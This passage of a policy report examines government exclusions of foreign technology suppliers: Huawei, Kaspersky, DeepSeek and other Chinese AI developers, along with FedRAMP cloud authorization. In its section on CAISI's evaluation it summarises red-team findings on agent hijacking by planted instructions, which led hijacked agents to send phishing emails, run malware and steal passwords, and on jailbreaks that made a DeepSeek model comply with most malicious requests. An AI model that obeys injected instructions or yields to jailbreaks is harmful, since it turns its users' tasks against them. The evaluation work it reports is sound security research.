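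Congress first provided $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC accepted about $5 billion of that as reasonable, so it could pay only about 40 percent of approved costs. Some carriers delayed the work or left it unfinished, and the FCC extended deadlines. Congress did not authorize the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, four years after the first appropriation. Until then, many carriers kept using equipment that the government had declared a threat to national security.

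Huawei's exclusion clearly benefited its remaining large rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. BT signed 5G deals with both in the autumn of 2020. Their gains are weak evidence of protectionist capture, because neither Britain nor the US had a domestic company of comparable size to protect. The concern is more serious in the European Union, where both companies are based and the Commission has proposed its own restrictions on high-risk suppliers.

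### Did exclusion make networks safer?

Excluding Huawei removes a danger that inspection could not. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. The committee added that raising Huawei's engineering standards would not protect Britain from flaws inserted on purpose. Removing the equipment also ends operators' dependence on Huawei for years of updates and spare parts, which is a risk because the Chinese government could put pressure on a Chinese supplier.

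It is harder to tell whether the networks are safer overall. Britain had no equivalent of the Banbury centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so there is no comparable public record of defects in the equipment that replaced Huawei's. A 2021 law also gave British operators new security duties whatever equipment they use, and the NCSC expected it to improve every supplier's products. Any improvement since then may be due more to that law than to Huawei's removal.

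Attackers can break into telecom networks without relying on Huawei equipment. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other carriers, even though the biggest American networks had little or no Huawei equipment.

Critics object that exclusion stops the buyer from learning about the supplier, which is partly true in Britain. The NCSC considered the centre essential for as long as Huawei equipment remained in use, and Huawei kept fixing reported flaws through the end of 2020, after the government had announced the ban. But the HCSEC Oversight Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products for inspection. The public no longer sees the findings. No annual report has appeared since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, which left unclear whether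 the Board still wrote them. The US had no such centre, so it lost much less knowledge by excluding Huawei.

Export controls, rather than the purchasing ban, caused some of the damage to inspection. Because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, it was also on the Entity List, and it had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company to keep it running. The controls probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for the outdated operating system in British networks, leaving operators more exposed while they waited for replacements.

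### Huawei's revenue and its break with American technology

Huawei's revenue rose from CNY721 billion in 2018 to CNY891 billion in 2020, even though the first Section 889 ban took effect during that period. It then fell 29% to CNY637 billion in 2021, but had recovered to CNY862 billion by 2024.

The drop came almost entirely from phones and other consumer products, whose sales fell by about half, or CNY240 billion. Huawei could no longer get the advanced chips it needed for its best phones, and it had sold its cheaper Honor brand in late 2020 because of the same shortage. Revenue from telephone operators, the business that purchasing bans threatened most directly, fell by about 7%. The bans cost Huawei contracts in Britain and some other Western countries, but export controls caused most of the financial harm.

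Export controls also did the most to push Huawei away from American technology, because a company that can no longer buy a chip has to redesign the products that use it. Huawei told the Oversight Board in 2019 that it was already replacing American components to comply with the controls. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and it now sells AI chips to Chinese developers who have limited access to American ones. China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2019, so the controls accelerated this change rather than starting it. Section 889 alone would have given Huawei much less reason to hurry, since it restricted American purchases from Huawei but left the company free to buy American parts.

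## Kaspersky: a supplier that changed its practices and was still banned

Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, is a better test than Huawei of what happens to a supplier that does more of what its critics ask, because Huawei's software never met the standard that British inspectors set. After the US government began removing Kaspersky's products from its own computers in 2017, the company moved much of its customers' data out of Russia, let visitors inspect its source code and hired outside auditors. The government still extended the ban to every customer in the country in 2024.

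### Why antivirus software worries governments

An antivirus program must be able to inspect everything on a computer, so it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It looks for "signatures", the patterns of known malware, and regularly downloads new signatures and program code from its supplier. When it finds a suspicious file that it doesn't recognise, it may send a copy to the supplier for analysis. Kaspersky's system for this is the Kaspersky Security Network, which users can decline to join.

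A hostile government could misuse all of these functions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Commerce Department decision that banned sales to US customers, describes several ways this could happen. Kaspersky's engineers could write detection rules that look for sensitive information instead of malware. For example, a rule that flagged every file containing the name of a weapons project would send copies to the company as if they were suspected viruses. An update could install malware. The company could also withhold new signatures from a chosen customer. Without changing its software, it could tell Russian intelligence which computers were running a program with a known flaw.

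Any antivirus supplier has these abilities. Kaspersky was different because it was subject to Russian law, which allows the Federal Security Service (FSB), the successor to the KGB, to demand a company's help. Kaspersky did not dispute this obligation during the Commerce Department's review.

*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), an appeals court ruling on the earlier federal bans, recounts similar testimony to Congress in 2017. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) official cited the software's broad access, the Russian laws and some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence. Another witness said Russia could reach federal computers through Kaspersky even without the company's willing help.

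### From federal computers to every US customer

In May 2017 Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of US intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers. All six said no. On 11 July GSA removed the company from its list of approved vendors, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017).

On 13 September, DHS issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, a compulsory order to most federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. The order did not cover national security systems, Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, or Kaspersky's own training and threat reports. Kaspersky had about two months to respond before DHS made a final decision in December. The company later told a court that this decision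 had been "a foregone conclusion".

Congress passed its own ban in November, before DHS had finished. From 1 October 2018, section 1634 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2018 barred the whole federal government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed, even in part. This closed the directive's gaps for embedded code and national security systems. The law had no expiry date and no procedure for the company to regain eligibility.

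Kaspersky sued, arguing that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder. The US Constitution forbids such laws, which punish a named party without a trial. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the argument on 30 November 2018. The government conceded that the law singled Kaspersky out, so the court had to decide whether the law punished the company.

The most important test was whether the burden on Kaspersky was so out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext. Writing for the three judges, Tatel found that protecting federal networks was a serious purpose and that the burden was limited, because all other customers could still buy the software. He called the law "prophylactic, not punitive" and compared it to a customer taking its business elsewhere.

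Kaspersky had proposed milder alternatives, such as setting an expiry date for the ban, allowing federal use if the company stopped operating in Russia, or relying on debarment, the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Tatel answered that debarment blocks only future contracts, so it would have left Kaspersky software on federal computers. He also reasoned that making the company leave Russia would have replaced one heavy burden with another, and that the Constitution did not require Congress to choose the least burdensome option. The court did not decide whether the allegations about Kaspersky were true, and it consulted the testimony only to establish what Congress had heard.

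The last step went well beyond procurement. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's sales to Americans, under rules on technology from "foreign adversaries". Commerce questioned the company, proposed a ban in October 2023 and received Kaspersky's counterproposals in January 2024. It announced the ban in June 2024, its first use of this power, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

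Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and stop sending updates to existing US customers on 29 September. Purely informational services, such as training and threat intelligence, remained legal. JD Supra reported that the Treasury also sanctioned twelve of the company's executives. In 2018 Tatel had stressed that private customers were still free to buy Kaspersky's products, but this was no longer true of its antivirus software.

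### What evidence was public

The most serious allegation was that Russian hackers had taken classified files from a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor's computer with the help of Kaspersky's software. News outlets reported this around the time of the 2017 directive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Kaspersky Lab said in its lawsuit that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The security commentator Graham Cluley wrote in *Kaspersky Lab plays Swiss gambit in attempt to assuage Russian spying fears* that he also saw no publicly shared evidence of wrongdoing.

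Commerce based its published decision on what the software can do and what Russian law requires, and did not accuse Kaspersky of a particular act of spying. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it used the company's own documents, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies.

The department did withhold the appendix with its detailed answers to Kaspersky's proposed safeguards, because the appendix contains confidential business information. Outsiders can therefore follow the general objection, but they cannot judge whether a particular safeguard would have worked.

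### The Global Transparency Initiative

Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, a month after the DHS directive. Company documents seen by Reuters described the planned Swiss data centre as a response to efforts to boycott Kaspersky in the US, Britain and Lithuania, according to Swissinfo's *Spying allegations*. A person who knew of the plans told The Moscow Times (2018) that Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and majority owner, was upset and would rather have spent the money elsewhere, "but he knows this is necessary". Such direct evidence that exclusions caused a supplier to change is rare.

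In May 2018 Kaspersky (2018) promised to move two operations to Zurich. It would store and process data there from users in Europe, North America and several Asia-Pacific countries, and it would compile and digitally sign its software and updates there. An independent Swiss organisation would supervise both operations.

Kaspersky completed the data move for Europe, the US and Canada about three years after launching the initiative, according to Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia*, and later added Latin America and the Middle East. In its running account of the initiative, Kaspersky does not report finishing the move of software assembly or appointing the supervisor. Those promises addressed the American objection more directly than the data move did. If an outside body had checked every update before release, staff in Russia would have found it harder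 to slip in malicious code.

The company also opened centres where customers and national cybersecurity regulators can examine its source code, updates and detection rules. There are now thirteen, though those in Rome and Utrecht offered only briefings when they opened. At centres that offer more than briefings, visitors can compile the code and compare the result with the software on sale. The same check took most of a decade to arrange for Huawei's equipment in Banbury. By the end of 2023 the centres had hosted 60 product reviews, according to Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative*.

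These reviews have limits. A match shows that the inspected code is the code on sale that day, but detection rules can change daily. Kaspersky also understandably refuses entry to any intelligence or law enforcement agency that can carry out offensive cyber operations, since such an agency might use what it learned to attack Kaspersky's customers. This presumably excludes the NSA, one of the few organisations with the skill to find a well-hidden back door.

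The outside audits cover less than their prominence suggests. Since 2019, accounting firms have examined how Kaspersky develops and releases its detection rules, and have confirmed that its controls protect the rules from unauthorized changes. Those controls help against an intruder or a rogue employee. They would not stop management from adding a rule at the FSB's demand, because that change would be authorized. A separate data security certificate covers several of the company's data centres, including one in Moscow.

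Kaspersky also publishes the number of requests it receives from governments. In the first half of 2026 it received 64, from five countries including Russia, and approved them all. It says 63 of them concerned technical information rather than personal data. Outsiders cannot check whether the count is complete, and a secret order would probably not appear in it.

The initiative cost $9.4 million over seven years, according to Kaspersky's *Scaling Security* (2025). That is about $1.3 million a year, or 0.16% of the company's 2025 revenue of $836 million. The low figure suggests that opening code to inspection is cheap and that Kaspersky did not fundamentally reorganise its business. Even so, the company may now be more open than its competitors. It reports scoring highest of 14 cybersecurity companies in a transparency study commissioned by the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce in Austria.

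### Objections to conduct and to jurisdiction

A buyer may object to a supplier's conduct, such as leaving known flaws unpatched, which the supplier can fix. Or it may object to the supplier's jurisdiction, because a government the buyer distrusts can give the supplier orders. DHS raised the second kind of objection in 2017, when it warned that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's access "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). By that reasoning, Kaspersky would be a risk even if it were entirely honest.

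The Commerce Department also found Kaspersky's proposed safeguards inadequate. It reasoned that changes to the company's US staff and operations would achieve little while employees in Russia could still reach customers' systems. Internal rules on data would not help because the company's leaders could change them at will. Protection against malicious code would not help either, because Kaspersky could pass on information about customers' computers without altering any code.

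If the objection is to Kaspersky's jurisdiction, better conduct cannot remove it, so the ban gives the company no reason to improve. Kaspersky did improve, but probably to keep its other customers. Consistent with this explanation, it later closed its American review centre in Woburn, Massachusetts, and then opened new ones in Seoul and Bogotá, where it could still sell its products.

Kaspersky could in principle have left Russia altogether. Commerce hinted at this when it complained that the proposed changes would not sever the US business from the foreign one. But a Russian company held the rights to the software, much of the development took place in Russia, and Eugene Kaspersky lived there. Swissinfo reported that people familiar with the company thought the Russian security services might resist even the data centre in Zurich. Neither Congress nor Commerce said how much separation would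 be enough, so the company would have spent an enormous amount with no assurance of being let back in.

Defenders of the ban can reply that it was meant to remove a risk, and that the government was never responsible for reforming Kaspersky. Tatel wrote that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause provable harm. Commerce added that Kaspersky's skill at catching viruses did not matter if Russia could use the software against the United States.

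This reply is convincing for federal systems. An agency can replace its antivirus program at a tolerable cost, whereas a single malicious update could expose an entire network. The case is weaker for a family's laptop, which interests the FSB less. But the reply also implies that a ban of this kind is not a way to improve a supplier's practices. It also does not apply to the Pentagon's later exclusion of Anthropic, because Anthropic is an American company subject to American law.

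### Other governments, sales and users

Britain and the Netherlands also objected to Russian jurisdiction over Kaspersky, but they acted more narrowly. In December 2017, Britain's NCSC told government departments never to use a Russia-based provider on systems that handled information classified SECRET or above, SecurityWeek reported. The Dutch government decided in May 2018 to phase out Kaspersky's antivirus software and advised companies providing critical services to do the same, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government knew of no concrete case of misuse in the Netherlands but said it could not rule one out.

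Kaspersky's revenue has grown despite the bans, reaching a record $822 million in 2024, up 11%, and rising again in 2025. These totals do not show how much it lost in the US, where it could make new sales until July 2024. Its business does seem to be shifting towards friendlier markets. In 2025 sales to consumers fell by 3% overall, which the company blamed on "geopolitical developments", but grew by 16% in Russia and neighbouring countries. If that continues, Western buyers will have less influence over how Kaspersky behaves.

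In *Russia's Cyber Firms Are Getting Rich During War*, Sherman (2025) treats record profits at Russian cybersecurity companies as a challenge to American efforts to isolate Russia technologically. But profits are a poor measure of whether the Kaspersky bans worked, because the government's stated aim was to remove the software from American computers, and Kaspersky can profit elsewhere without putting those computers at risk.

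The ban's effect on US users' security depends partly on what they installed instead. By its own count, Kaspersky finished in the top three in 94% of the 100 independent tests and reviews it entered in 2025, so some customers may have switched to a product that catches less malware. Anyone who kept the old program after September 2024 stopped receiving signature updates. Commerce had warned that Russia might expose Americans to attack by withholding those updates.

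## DeepSeek and other Chinese AI: bans on government devices and contracts

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, grew out of the hedge fund High Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many reasoning tests, and published the weights for free download. Within weeks, governments began barring DeepSeek from official devices.

American officials had two earlier cases to follow, Kaspersky and TikTok. The 2017 order against Kaspersky's software led to a 2018 law on supply-chain risks (Mayer Brown, 2025), and DHS used that law against DeepSeek in 2026.

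### The TikTok ban

In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, from devices of the federal executive branch. In 2023 the government extended the ban to contractors' devices, including employees' own phones if they used them for government work. The law contained no conditions that ByteDance could meet to regain access.

Before the device ban, during talks about whether its app could stay in the country, TikTok announced a plan called Project Texas, which it priced at $1.5 billion. The US company Oracle would store American users' data and inspect the app's code, and a separate subsidiary, with directors acceptable to the government, would run the sensitive parts of the US business. TikTok was trying to keep its private users, who were worth far more to it than those on government phones.

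US officials doubted that they could check whether ByteDance was keeping its promises. The Justice Department later told an appeals court that the source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell the US app or see it banned, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed it to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. The threat of losing the whole American market led to this change of ownership, but there is no sign that the device ban alone changed anything.

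Lawmakers still used the TikTok device ban as a model for restricting DeepSeek. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the app, as the TikTok law did.

### Who has banned what

US states were the first to act. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek by executive action, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order covers state wireless networks as well as state devices, so visitors to a state office are barred from using DeepSeek on their own phones over the office Wi-Fi.

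Other governments acted just as quickly. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Australia ordered it removed from all federal government systems and devices that month, and Taiwan barred it from government agencies and critical infrastructure.

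The Pentagon's ban became law in December 2025. Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer. The ban also covers companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military or intelligence operations, and "mission critical functions".

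Contractors may not use DeepSeek or other banned Chinese AI to perform a Pentagon contract. An aircraft maker could not use DeepSeek to draft the manual for a military helicopter, but it could do so for a civilian one. Section 889, the law against Huawei, is broader because it covers equipment that a contractor uses anywhere in its business.

The secretary only has to consider excluding other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) makes this distinction, but several other summaries miss it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describe the law as if it already banned AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A contractor that followed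 such a summary would drop Alibaba's models even though it had no legal need to.

Civilian agencies were the last to be told to stop using DeepSeek. DHS signed the order on 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If DHS counted from the date of signature, the deadline passed about four weeks before the order was published.

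The 2018 law also bars contractors from supplying or using an excluded company's products when performing a contract that the exclusion order covers, and requires them to keep checking a government website for new orders, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains.

A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems. It had not passed by 19 October 2026, when its sponsor, Republican congressman John Moolenaar, promoted it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

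### Data, censorship and weak safeguards

Officials have given three main reasons for these bans, often without distinguishing between them. The DHS order warns that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to obtain a company's data. It also says DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities and the models may contain malware. Other critics object that the models repeat Chinese government propaganda.

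These problems need different remedies, and they do not all affect someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on a separate server.

| Objection | DeepSeek's own app or online service | Copy running on an American server | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Applies | Does not apply if the operator keeps the data in the US | Host the model elsewhere |
| Censored or slanted answers | Applies | Applies, since training put the slant in the weights | Retrain the model |
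| Weak resistance to misuse and attack | Applies | Applies, though the operator can add filters | Better safety training, plus filters |

DeepSeek could resolve much of the third objection by changing its conduct, but not the first, which is mainly about jurisdiction, as it was with Kaspersky.

The second and third can overlap. The US security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended the increase, which may have been a side effect of political training.

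### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The most detailed official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other agencies.

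Two sets of tests dealt with security. One covered "agent hijacking", in which a model acting on a user's behalf, for example by sorting email, comes across instructions to do something else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

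Jailbreaking means rewording a forbidden request to get past a model's refusals. With one common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, has downloadable weights, as R1-0528 does, but NIST's summary does not give its score separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from open release and how much from DeepSeek's training.

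DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. None of the main findings concerned where user data goes, which was the chief reason for the early bans.

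CAISI is not a neutral party. The president's AI plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, a modest bias in the choice of tests could not explain security gaps this large. The tested models are also now more than a year old.

None of the American bans sets a condition for reconsidering it, such as DeepSeek's jailbreak rate falling below 10%. CAISI's evaluation could have provided such a target, but several governments had acted more than six months before CAISI published any results.

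### What a ban on a supplier misses

Governments can block an app by name, but open weights are much harder to control. A company can download DeepSeek's model, run it in the United States, train it further and sell the result under its own name. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity did roughly this when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about Tiananmen Square.

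Other American companies build on Chinese models. Microsoft and Amazon put R1 on their cloud services within weeks of its release. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service assistant relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Cursor launched a coding model built from Moonshot's Kimi, which it acknowledged only after users noticed. A contractor that bought Cursor's tool at launch could not easily have known where the model came from.

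The DHS order is meant to close this gap by covering third-party products, but its wording is vague. According to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which quotes the BBC, "developed using" might mean a product that sends requests to DeepSeek's models, or any app whose programmers once used DeepSeek to help write code. Some services choose a model automatically for each request, so an agency could be using DeepSeek without knowing it. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes third-party uses as a major tracking problem.

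Contractors will probably have to enforce the ban. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), Freshfields expects that defence contractors, and even distant subcontractors, will have to certify that they comply with Section 1532 and will be liable under the False Claims Act if they are wrong. They would then have to ask every software supplier which model its product uses. American companies, including some that have never dealt with DeepSeek, would bear the cost of the ban, but buyers might learn more about where the models they use come from.

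Open release also limits which safety practices a purchasing rule could improve. A developer that gives its model's weights away has no need to protect them from theft, and it cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a copy privately. Strengthening the safeguards in its next model does not change existing copies of the old one. A government that wants to influence such a developer would therefore have to concentrate on how the developer trains and tests a model before release.

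### Little to lose and little sign of change

According to *Beijing Hits Back* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, the DHS order covers 102 agencies, but no public disclosure shows that any of them was using DeepSeek in working systems beforehand. DeepSeek's models are mostly free, and an agency that ran one on an American cloud would probably have paid the cloud company rather than DeepSeek. The developer therefore probably lost almost nothing directly from the ban.

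The bans do not apply to private use, and they do not seem to have discouraged it either. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, the period in which the first bans took effect. However, the increase began around the release of R1, and a download does not show that anyone used the model.

DeepSeek has changed some of its practices, but for reasons other than the bans on government use. In South Korea, the privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the app in February 2025, soon after the ministries blocked it on their own computers. The regulator found that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek said it had ended those transfers. It also revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to stores in April. The regulator controlled access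 to millions of ordinary users and had named specific faults. The ministries' blocks did not give DeepSeek the same incentive to change, or a way to have them lifted.

DeepSeek also added information about R1's safety and training data to its September 2025 paper in *Nature* because the journal's reviewers asked for it. It promised Italy's consumer protection authority clearer warnings that its chatbot's answers might be false. There is no comparable public evidence that a government device ban led DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to test for dangerous capabilities or strengthen a model's refusals.

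The bans may still be worthwhile as a precaution. By CAISI's measure, agencies give up little without DeepSeek, since better American models are available to them at low prices. The bans bring American developers few direct sales, because DeepSeek had hardly any government business to take over.

### The distillation advisory

A newer complaint about Chinese developers concerns distillation and has less to do with the buyer's safety. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer might send Claude a million programming problems, collect the solutions and train its own model to imitate them. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

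In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, Lawfare reported. In April, the White House sent agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through middlemen to hide the requests' origin. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these campaigns are the core of the companies' development strategy and threaten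 "U.S. technological leadership".

The Chinese embassy called the accusations in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After DHS published its ban in October, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Chan (2026), *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. China also maintains purchasing lists that favour its own suppliers.

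Distillation could become a reason for later bans, though it was not the stated reason for the DHS ban, which the department signed six weeks before the advisory appeared. Just Security published a proposal to punish the companies by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List and to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under Section 1532, the Secretary of Defense must consider excluding AI from companies on either list. Listing would add little for the six companies, because the section already treats any AI developer based in China the same way. It would matter more for a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

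Distillation differs from the location of DeepSeek's servers as a ground for exclusion because a company could stop doing it. But it directly harms American developers, not the agency that uses the model. Training on Claude's outputs doesn't make DeepSeek more dangerous to a tax office that runs it on its own computers. The government can reasonably treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security, but a ban based on distillation would also protect Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from cheaper competitors. It would therefore carry a greater risk of protectionist capture than a ban based on where user data goes.

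## FedRAMP: US authorization of cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives suppliers requirements to meet, whereas the bans on DeepSeek do not specify what the company would have to fix to regain access. FedRAMP's requirements cover the security of cloud services, the software and computing power that customers use over the internet instead of running their own machines. ChatGPT and similar products are cloud services, so FedRAMP is the main security check on the AI that civilian agencies buy.

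### How a supplier gets authorized

Under FedRAMP's original process, which it is now replacing, the requirements depend on how much harm a breach could do. The harm would be limited at the Low level, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High, as with many police and health systems. Each level has its own set of controls, or specific safeguards, such as a second login step for administrators. The sets FedRAMP published in 2023 contain 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that about three-quarters of the authorizations large agencies were using in April 2023 were Moderate.

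The usual route has five steps:

1. The supplier writes a plan that explains how its service meets each control.
2. It hires an accredited outside assessor, which tests the controls and reports the results.
3. The supplier lists the remaining weaknesses and says when it will fix them.
4. A sponsoring agency reviews the documents and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an "authority to operate".
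5. FedRAMP's office, which is part of GSA, does its own review and marks the service as authorized on a public Marketplace.

Another agency can then rely on the same documents instead of starting again, though it must still issue its own authority to operate. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, including some in government, took an authorization to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk.

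After authorization, the supplier has to maintain its security, which has traditionally meant monthly scans for known flaws and regular reassessment. This monitoring has been patchy. FedRAMP says suppliers mostly used their lists of planned fixes to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. FedRAMP (2026) also reports that its 2025 messages about an emergency security directive "systematically failed to reach" suppliers because of neglected inboxes. It now sends test messages, and suppliers must respond to keep their certification.

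### From a budget-office memo to a statute

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created FedRAMP with a memo in December 2011. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal standard differently. The memo required agencies to use FedRAMP-approved services and gave them until June 2014 to make their existing services comply.

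OMB did little to enforce the rule. In late 2022, nine of the 23 agencies whose answers GAO reviewed were still using unauthorized services. Suppliers wanted an authorization anyway because it gave them access to many customers at once. The number of authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 1,478 in April 2023. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards, so the programme also affected companies that sold nothing to civilian agencies.

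Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. Under the statute, agencies must presume that an authorized service's security is adequate. In July 2024, OMB replaced its 2011 FedRAMP memo with one intended to expand the FedRAMP Marketplace rapidly.

Authorization is a minimum requirement for using a cloud service, but a supplier does not always need it to bid. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that suppliers can win its cloud contracts without an existing certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

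### Cost, delay and the advantage of size

GAO asked 13 suppliers what their authorizations had cost between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.5 million. These figures are hard to compare because some suppliers left out their own staff's time. One small business that counted labour, the assessor and changes to its systems put the total at $3 million. Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (2016) added $1 million a year for monitoring.

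For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 15% of that revenue. Anthropic earned that much about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The expense is therefore a serious barrier to a small software company but hardly matters to a frontier developer.

Small suppliers also struggled to find a sponsor. Agencies told some suppliers that they wanted to use the service but not to pay for the review, which typically cost $69,000 to $400,000. Suppliers that already did a lot of business with the federal government could more easily find an agency willing to do the review.

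FedRAMP (2025) called itself "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final authorizations took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The slow process protected established suppliers from competition, although there is no sign that anyone designed it to do so.

The outside assessor accounts for a good part of the cost. One supplier told GAO that its assessor cost about $367,000, and the average in the Federal Times breakdown was $500,000. FedRAMP does not see these costs, because suppliers hire assessors privately. In January 2026 it proposed requiring suppliers and assessors to report assessment costs, which the 2022 law requires it to review. It dropped the plan a month later, according to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026).

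### The 2023 theft of government email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The officials used Microsoft's Exchange Online, and ProPublica reports that the hackers got into the company's Government Community Cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized.

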